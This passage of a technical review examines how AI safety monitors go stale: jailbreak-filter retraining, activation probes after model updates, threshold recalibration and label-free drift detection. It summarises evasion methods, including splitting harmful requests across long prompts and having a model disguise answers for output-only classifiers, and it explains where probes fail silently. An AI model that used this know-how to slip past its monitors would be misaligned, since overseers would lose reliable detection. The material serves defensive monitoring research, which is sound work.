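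The filters learn from examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this as a way to keep up with new threats, because staff can revise the description and generate new training data. This makes the description reference data too, and a threat missing from it is likely to be missing from the examples.

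Some refreshes are meant to reduce false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the filters stricter than it considered ideal and planned to relax them later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August. In the company's tests, the update cut by about 85% the number of biology questions that the system passed to a less capable model. That figure measures the benefit to ordinary users, but judging the update's effect on safety would also require knowing what share of harmful questions the filter missed before and after the change.

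### What fresh attack reports add

0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks through a bug-bounty programme, trained its jailbreak detector once with 3,426 reported attacks and once without them. The reports made up only 5% of the training data, but the detector missed 12.1% of attacks on a public test when trained with them and 77.5% when trained without them.

Part of this increase comes from keeping the same threshold for both versions, because the version without the reports flagged few prompts of any kind. Its false-positive rate fell from 9% to 1%. But its AUROC dropped from 0.954 to 0.733, so a new threshold would not have fixed it. Performance fell most on attacks that add odd strings of text to a prompt, and less on persuasive prompts in ordinary language, which are better represented in public data.

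The experiment shows how much worse the detector performs when its data lacks whole types of attack. It doesn't measure the effect of ageing data, because 0DIN removed the reports by source, not by date. The company designed the detector to be retrained every month or quarter, but the experiment can't show whether that is often enough.

### When new examples are not enough

Some attacks succeed because a filter reads only part of an exchange, not because its training data lacks examples. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request across a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to recognise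 the disguise, however recent its training data.

The researchers replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Later versions used less compute by running a lightweight check first. Red-teamers attacked each system, and the table shows how many jailbreaks obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

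| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks found | Found per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with an activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed four of the eight questions and the payments to red-teamers during the testing period.

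Two of the attacks that got around the old filters also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied them to difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filters first use a fast classifier to identify conversations about sensitive subjects such as biology, then examine only those conversations with a classifier that needs more compute. Subjects probably change more slowly than the wording of jailbreaks, so the first classifier may need updating less often, though attackers can disguise the subject too.

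Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by human testers because developers who rely on synthetic tests may fit their filters too closely to a few cases. They do not specify how often to run these attacks. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Retraining a classifier does not fix these bugs.

### Updates in a commercial product

The most detailed account of how a deployed filter is updated comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and could handle three or four a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done most of this work since April 2026. The system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work.

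Staff first confirm that the filter has a gap and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. For a gap concerning gambling, the harmless half includes prompts that discourage gambling, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the whole subject. The system keeps every prompt that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easy ones.

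It then trains a new filter from the original base model, using the prompts it has kept from every round, so a faulty update does not carry over to the next version. The new filter goes into service only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 0.95 and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than 0.05.

The table follows six threats through six updates, one for each threat.

| Threat | F1, original filter | F1, just before its own update | F1, just after | F1, after all six updates |
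|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Physically dangerous falsehoods | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Updates for other threats helped only a little. Five of them together raised the score on mathematical notation from 0.58 to 0.69, and the update for mathematical notation then raised it to 0.97. The filter also retained what it had learned about earlier threats. Its scores on six public tests mostly held steady or rose, but the gambling update lowered one score from 0.78 to 0.74, which later recovered to 0.77.

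The original filter missed 57% of the harmful gambling prompts and flagged 67% of the harmless role-play prompts. Lowering its threshold would have caught more of the gambling prompts but also blocked more of the harmless role-play prompts, so changing a single threshold could not have fixed both problems. After the updates, the filter caught about 98% of harmful prompts in both groups and flagged less than 2% of harmless ones.

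Ming and colleagues also tried training on only the difficult prompts from a new batch. The F1 score was about 0.09 lower for both gambling and role-play, even though the labels had been checked. Wrong labels may have contributed to the poor result when Piet's group retrained only on uncertain prompts, but this finding suggests that leaving out easy examples may also have hurt.

Finding a gap in a filter's coverage is harder to automate than closing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. The test of its learning used 992 jailbreaks that the filter had already flagged as unfamiliar, so it left out attacks the filter would miss. In Sangfor's comparison, the filter never reacted to either kind of false claim, because those prompts looked like ordinary text. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring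 the whole stream of attacks for changes instead of judging each prompt separately.

Sangfor's system closed 14 of the 15 gaps that came up between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handle poorly. Staff still confirm every gap before an update begins, partly because this makes the process harder to poison.

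The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone notices a threat. The coverage formula from the theory section includes that time in the delay, so a jailbreak that circulates for three weeks before anyone discovers it has been usable for about 22 days by the time the new filter is ready. The published tests also can't show how long each repair lasts, because they measure the later filters on the same prompts as before, not on what attackers tried next.

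## Experiments on monitors after the monitored model is updated

A jailbreak filter that reads text becomes stale when prompts change, but an update to the monitored model can make an activation probe stale even if the prompts stay the same. Researchers can test this by running the same prompts through the model before and after an update, so they don't need an archive or simulated traffic.

### What a probe takes from one version of a model

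At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A typical probe reads one layer. It rescales each activation using the average and spread it had on the training prompts, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b.

Here z₁ to z_d are the rescaled activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. The monitor flags the prompt if the score reaches the threshold T. The developers chose the layer, averages, spreads, weights and threshold using one version of the model, so an update can make any of them wrong.

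If an update changes the i-th rescaled activation by δᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d, so large changes can cancel out and small ones can add up to a large one. If every prompt's score rises by the same amount, as in the AUROC example in the first section, only the threshold needs to change. If each prompt's score changes by a different random amount, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more and the AUROC falls, and changing the threshold can't restore it.

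### Simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated model updates by adding random noise to activations. They took 10,000 comments from news websites, half of them toxic, and trained a toxicity classifier on the activations of small Qwen models, with each comment's activation vector scaled to length 1. They then froze the classifier and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number in the test vectors. The AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance level.

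The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator watching average confidence would have seen only a modest drop while the classifier stopped working.

The noise rotated the activations by about 31°, much more than the roughly 1° given in the paper. It affected all 896 numbers in each comment's activations, so its total length was about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, compared with 1 for the original activations.

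Real updates can rotate a model's activations considerably with little effect on a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The cosine between a prompt's old and new activations ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 (angles of 16° to 38°), but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.011.

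The likely reason is that random noise shifts each comment's activations independently, whereas an update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the activations for similar prompts tend to shift together. Sahoo and colleagues warn that their noise may not resemble real updates. They report that AUROC collapsed when they added the same vector to every comment's activations. This is hard to explain because, by their formula, it should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost unchanged. Their experiment is evidence that confidence is a poor way to detect broken probes, but it can't show how often real updates break them.

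### Twelve updates to two models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four monitors on real updates to two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The monitors were probes meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on the original models, then froze them and tested them after each of twelve updates.

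Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were fine-tunes, which train the model further to change its behaviour. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Three kept the adapter separate, three merged the same adapters into the model, and one, called QLoRA, trained an adapter on a quantised model.

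With six layers and five random training samples per probe, the design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 cells. A large drop in the table is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
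| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning held in both models. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what a model does, while fine-tuning has no such constraint and can change the model's activations.

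The percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests, because merging an adapter barely changed the results and the fine-tuning rows therefore rest on eight trained adapters, four per model. QLoRA also looks worse than LoRA partly because its only adapter came from safety training, while the LoRA rows average over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did. This table covers all twelve updates, including quantisation.

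| Monitor | AUROC before (median) | Large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

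Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of a text, which the model may represent in minor features that fine-tuning easily displaces. The models with the privacy adapter were also trained to rewrite this kind of text. Another possible reason is that the personal-information probe was the weakest to begin with.

The monitors rank differently in the last column, where the high-stakes monitor loses most. This measure is noisy because each test had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them. Still, it is a warning that the loss at the strict settings operators use can be larger than a small fall in AUROC suggests.

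Duan also trained a program to predict which monitors an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. When it chose 30% of the cells for checking, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. For a model not in its training data, though, its ranking was hardly better than one from a table of past averages.

### Realigning activations without labels

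Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So the updated models' activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

Retraining the probe requires running labelled prompts through the new model, whereas realignment can use unlabelled ones. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map, A, that converts each prompt's new activations into an approximation of its old ones. The operator then applies the unchanged probe to A × h′ instead of the new activations h′. For example, if an update only rotated all activations by 30°, A would rotate them back.

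Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, a lenient standard that typical results far exceeded. The personal-information monitor's AUROC, which had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of old and new activations, the repair failed, as expected.

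Realignment requires the old model, or at least its stored activations for a set of prompts. A company may have neither if its supplier replaces the model overnight.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Duan measured how well probes ranked prompts after an update. Shire and Kim also kept the threshold frozen and counted the prompts it flagged. They trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts, chose the layer that worked best on the old model, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to the updated model and changed nothing else.

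Their 18 main comparisons cover 16 public updates, two of which they tested on two sets of prompts. The nine comparisons in the first group all start from a base model, and eight of them end with its chat version. The nine in the second group mostly cover later versions and training stages of chat models, though one of them also starts from a base model. Here are seven of the 18:

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
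|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Tulu-3-8B, first to second training stage | 0.8 | 82.5%, 77.8% | 0.987, 0.986 |
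| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row is the case from the opening section in which false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple in the table is above 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. The monitor caught twice as many harmful prompts after this update, but only because it flagged far more prompts of every kind. At a middle layer of the same model, the share of safe but alarming-sounding prompts that it flagged, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", rose from 5% to 48%.

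The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

Eight of the nine comparisons in the first group failed, compared with three of the nine in the second, but this doesn't show that turning a base model into a chat model is the riskier update. In the first group, Shire and Kim gave chat models plain text without the formatting those models expect. In three comparisons in the second group, the formatting changed along with the model. When Shire and Kim repeated the second group with a probe that read only the last position of the prompt, all three of those results changed category.

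The most dangerous result is the last row. The update was a routine one, from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the same chat model, with no change in formatting. If the purchasing service from the first section used this probe, the month would look like this:

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts flagged, out of 1,000 | 738 | 365 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | about 550 |
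| All alarms | 10,728 | about 915 |
| Precision | 7% | 40% |

The number of alarms falls by more than 90%, so the operator would notice a change. The operator could easily mistake it for an improvement, because customers complain less and a much larger share of the alarms is correct, but the monitor misses 635 harmful prompts a month instead of 262.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model assumes that the update shifts and stretches the scores without changing the shape of their distribution, so that an old score s becomes

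s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The monitor flags a prompt if s′ is at least T. Solving for s gives

s ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁) × σ₀/σ₁.

The update therefore has the same effect as keeping the old model and moving the threshold to the value on the right. The predicted false-positive rate is the fraction of old scores at or above that value.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 63.3 then flags 1% of them.

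| After the update | Mean | Standard deviation | False-positive rate at 63.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Scores rise | 46 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Scores spread out | 40 | 12 | 2.6% |
| Scores rise and spread out | 46 | 12 | 7.5% |
| Scores fall and bunch together | 35 | 9 | 0.08% |

In the fourth row, moving the threshold on the old scores from 63.3 to 54.4 would have had the same effect. If the harmful prompts' scores shift and stretch in the same way, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same in every row.

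The update increases false positives by a smaller factor when the threshold is looser. With a threshold of 56.4, which flags 5% of harmless prompts before the update, the change in the fourth row raises the rate to 19%. This is about four times the old rate, compared with 7.5 times at the stricter threshold. After the first Mistral update, false positives rise 17-fold from a 1% target but only fivefold from a 5% target, though the monitor with the looser threshold then flags about a quarter of all harmless prompts.

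Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for the second group of updates before they had any scores. The model's predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of those rates hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 that did change, the model was that close in 17, while a simpler version that used only the change in the mean was that close in 9.

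### Checking the threshold after an update

The two-moment model can explain a change but not forecast one, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts. For a practical check, Shire and Kim used the stored harmless prompts that had set the threshold. The operator runs these through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

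G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, scores that rise and spread out give a G of about 7.5.

The test of this estimated-rate check covered 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group and used separate prompts to measure the true change. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

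| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above T | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting how many stored prompts reach the old threshold works about as well as the formula. The general test, which compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update, raises too many false alarms because scores can change a lot without many prompts crossing the threshold.

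None of these checks needs new labels, because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are harmless. But only the fall in AUROC involves harmful prompts. An operator also has to keep some labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the monitor still catches.

Measures of how similar two models are internally would be a poor guide to whether a monitor still works after an update. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 at every layer, where 1 means identical, yet the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled. Similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary by chance. Varshney (2026) points out in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that two estimates of the same direction in a model differ because each comes from a limited sample. A published cosine of 0.996 between a direction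 before and after quantisation therefore needs to be compared with the cosine between two estimates from the same model. The study that reported the 0.996 figure didn't give its sample size.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can set the threshold again:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model.
2. Score them with the unchanged probe.
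3. Choose the new threshold that 1% of them reach.

Shire and Kim report that, across the nine comparisons in their first group, the false-positive rate with 1,000 stored prompts returned on average to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Those averages over many random splits conceal how much a single re-set can miss by. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of stored prompts. If the true false-positive rate is p, the rate measured on n prompts will usually be within 2 × √(p/n) of it, as long as p is small. To keep this margin below a fraction r of p, the operator needs

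n ≈ 4/(r²p).

With a target p of 1%, a margin of a quarter of the target (r = 0.25) requires 6,400 harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, r is 0.63, so one re-set could easily produce a rate from 0.4% to 1.6%. The purchasing company's 10,000 stored prompts would keep the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A target of 0.1% would require ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

Berlin, who works at Cisco, applies the same idea to every threshold at once. With each new release, a program converts the detector's raw scores to a scale on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%, so other software that uses the scores can keep its settings. In a test on card payments, the false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their targets for targets from 0.1% to 10%. The test used one detector and a random split of the data, so it measured how precise the conversion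 is, but not how precise it remains after an update.

Re-setting a threshold controls the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the monitor caught 79% of harmful prompts with the frozen threshold. Re-setting the threshold lowered this to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. In most of the other comparisons, the monitor caught about as many as before the update, or more. The published results for re-set thresholds don't cover the chat update that halved detection, so it is unclear how much of that loss a new threshold would recover.

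The choice of prompts also matters for other repairs. Shire and Kim tried recomputing the averages and spreads that the probe uses to rescale activations. This worked fairly well with a sample that was half harmful, like the original training data. With a sample of traffic that was 99% harmless, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target. The original averages lay between those of harmful and harmless prompts, which kept harmless scores low. Recomputing them on mostly harmless traffic moves the zero point towards harmless prompts, which raises their scores.

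Another repair sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of live traffic as before. It worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5% around the time of the update, the repaired monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, because keeping the flagged share constant required a higher threshold.

An operator who realigns activations still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the realignment map, each on 27 updates or fine-tunes. AUROC held up throughout, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. Anyone who can write to stored references or retraining data can poison them, so operators have to control where both come from.

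### Why the studies disagree

Separating AUROC from the false-positive rate resolves some of the disagreement. Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused after an update, while Shire and Kim find that most of the frozen thresholds they tested fail. Both can be right about the same models, because a probe's AUROC can stay the same while its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changes.

The two studies' AUROC results also differ. Duan found large drops in more than 40% of fine-tuned cells, while Shire and Kim found none in their 18 main comparisons. In nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own, Shire and Kim found a median change of about −0.009, compared with Duan's −0.037.

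The choice of layer probably explains part of this gap. Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, used the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, the AUROC of Shire and Kim's probes fell by as much as 0.106. Shire and Kim also trained their probes on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used fewer than 600. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, and Shire and Kim treat the difference as unexplained.

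The purpose of an update matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral base model on general instructions and on safety data for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with general instructions and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The errors were largest after the shortest runs. Each figure comes from a single training run. If the pattern holds more widely, an update meant to make a model safer is a particularly good reason to check its monitors.

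Monitors that are stable after some updates may not be stable after others. Duan's most stable monitor, which detects requests that a model should refuse, used the XSTest prompts, and at most 12% of its fine-tuned cells had a large drop. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same prompts and one of the same models but fine-tuned on different refusal data. Their ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average.

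### Probes that carry over between models

Bakker and Louizos wanted a probe that would keep working when the model changes. Their probe's inputs are the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. An operator can therefore train the probe on one model and apply it to another after running the anchors through the new model, without any new labels.

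Across two safety datasets, these transferred probes kept on average 85% of the above-chance AUROC (the part above 0.5) of probes trained on the monitored model. On one dataset, those probes scored 0.949 and the transferred probes 0.864. The losses were larger at low false-positive rates. Transfer failed for some models. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79.

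The anchored probes were also more robust to updates. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on 512 examples of refusals.

| Model and method | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −9.8 | −7.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −8.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −5.8 | −7.5 | −1.2 |
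| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −5.1 | −6.5 | −0.4 |

Some of the benefit may come from combining six layers, since single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers.

The anchors are reference data too, and refreshing them did not reliably help. For the results in the table, the monitor compared the updated model's activations with the old model's anchor activations. If an update rotated all activations together, running the anchors through the updated model would restore the original angles. When Bakker and Louizos tried this with the six-layer probe, the results were often similar to those with the old anchor activations, but for Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA the loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

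## Experiments on noticing staleness without labels

An operator usually knows when a model is updated and can check the monitor's threshold that day. But users' requests and attackers' methods change without notice, and correct labels arrive late or never. The operator still steadily receives the monitor's own scores, so researchers have tested whether a change in those scores can serve as a warning.

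### The largest gap between two curves

The usual tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how much two sets of numbers differ. Each set gets a cumulative curve, F(x), which gives the share of its scores at or below x. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Suppose a guard classifier gave five stored prompts the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five recent prompts the scores 25, 50, 60, 80 and 90.

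| Score x | Stored scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 60 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 70 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 90 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at a score of 40. With five scores in each set, chance produces a gap at least this large 36% of the time. With 100 in each set, chance produces a gap of 0.2 or more only about 4% of the time.

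### Comparing recent scores with a frozen window

Leong tested one version of the monitor that freezes the first 100 scores of a stream as a reference and keeps a sliding window of the latest 100. Each new score replaces the oldest one in the window, and the monitor recomputes the gap. If every new prompt scores higher than all the reference prompts, k new prompts in the window produce a gap of about k/100, so the gap reaches a threshold of 0.3 after about 30 new prompts.

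Testing after every prompt makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance at some point in the stream, so the threshold has to account for the whole stream. Leong ran 50 streams with no shift through the monitor, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Only the few highest values determine that percentile, so another 50 streams might give a noticeably different threshold.

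A threshold that ignores sample size can make an alarm useless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. One of them, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the old and new share in each. With 50 records a day and the standard threshold of 0.2, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it averaged 1.6 days with false alarms. Chance alone makes the index average about 9/n for n new records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

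### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong tested the KS monitor on two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The four classifiers, five kinds of prompt, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores) made 800 streams. The table shows the average number of prompts between the shift and the alarm.

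| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reworded harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful text inside long harmless text | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful prompts with odd strings added | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift produced no alarm. 694 of the 800 streams (86.8%) met this standard. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm too early, on the matching stream, or both. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

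False alarms occurred in 2.0% of the matching streams for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa, with the other two in between. Each matching stream had 500 prompts, so the purchasing service's million prompts a month would fill 2,000 streams and produce roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a month. The real number could be higher, because the matching streams came from the same pool of prompts used to set the threshold.

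### Why an alarm does not show a loss of accuracy

The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores will set off the alarm quickly, even though it is working well. If the classifier missed a new attack by giving it the same low scores as harmless prompts, the distribution of scores would hardly change and the alarm would not go off.

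A side effect of the set-up illustrates the problem. The software cut every new prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long prompts the classifiers received only the harmless text around the harmful passage. The monitor still raised an alarm in every stream. The text had changed, but in those 200 prompts the classifiers had no harmful text to miss.

Some losses of accuracy do not show in the scores. Under concept drift, requests may look exactly as they did before, as when a bakery replaces a scam at the same web address. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of every statistic computed from them. In the study's simulation of such a change, none of its label-free measures changed.

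Changes in rare harmful prompts are also hard to detect. If a share s of traffic changes, the true gap between the old and new curves cannot exceed s. In a simulation by Leong, the KS monitor detected 80% of shifts only when new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. At the purchasing service, harmful prompts are 0.1% of traffic, so even a complete change in attackers' methods could widen the gap by at most 0.001. With a million scores in each window, chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 70% of the time.

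CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, can find weaker shifts. In the same simulation, it detected a 4% share of new prompts after about 930 steps. Its false alarm rate on more varied traffic is unclear, because the rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

Other monitors try to react only to harmful changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors, then raises an alarm if the share of such cases rises. The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle hire, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet nearly always, at least three quarters of the cases it flagged were real large errors.

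The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the second model does not pick out more low-error cases after a shift than before, which nobody can confirm without labels. The second model also learns from labelled data, so it may miss an attack unlike anything in that data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) has the same aim but uses disagreement between models. Its detection rates varied considerably from run to run.

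### Varied traffic and old reference windows

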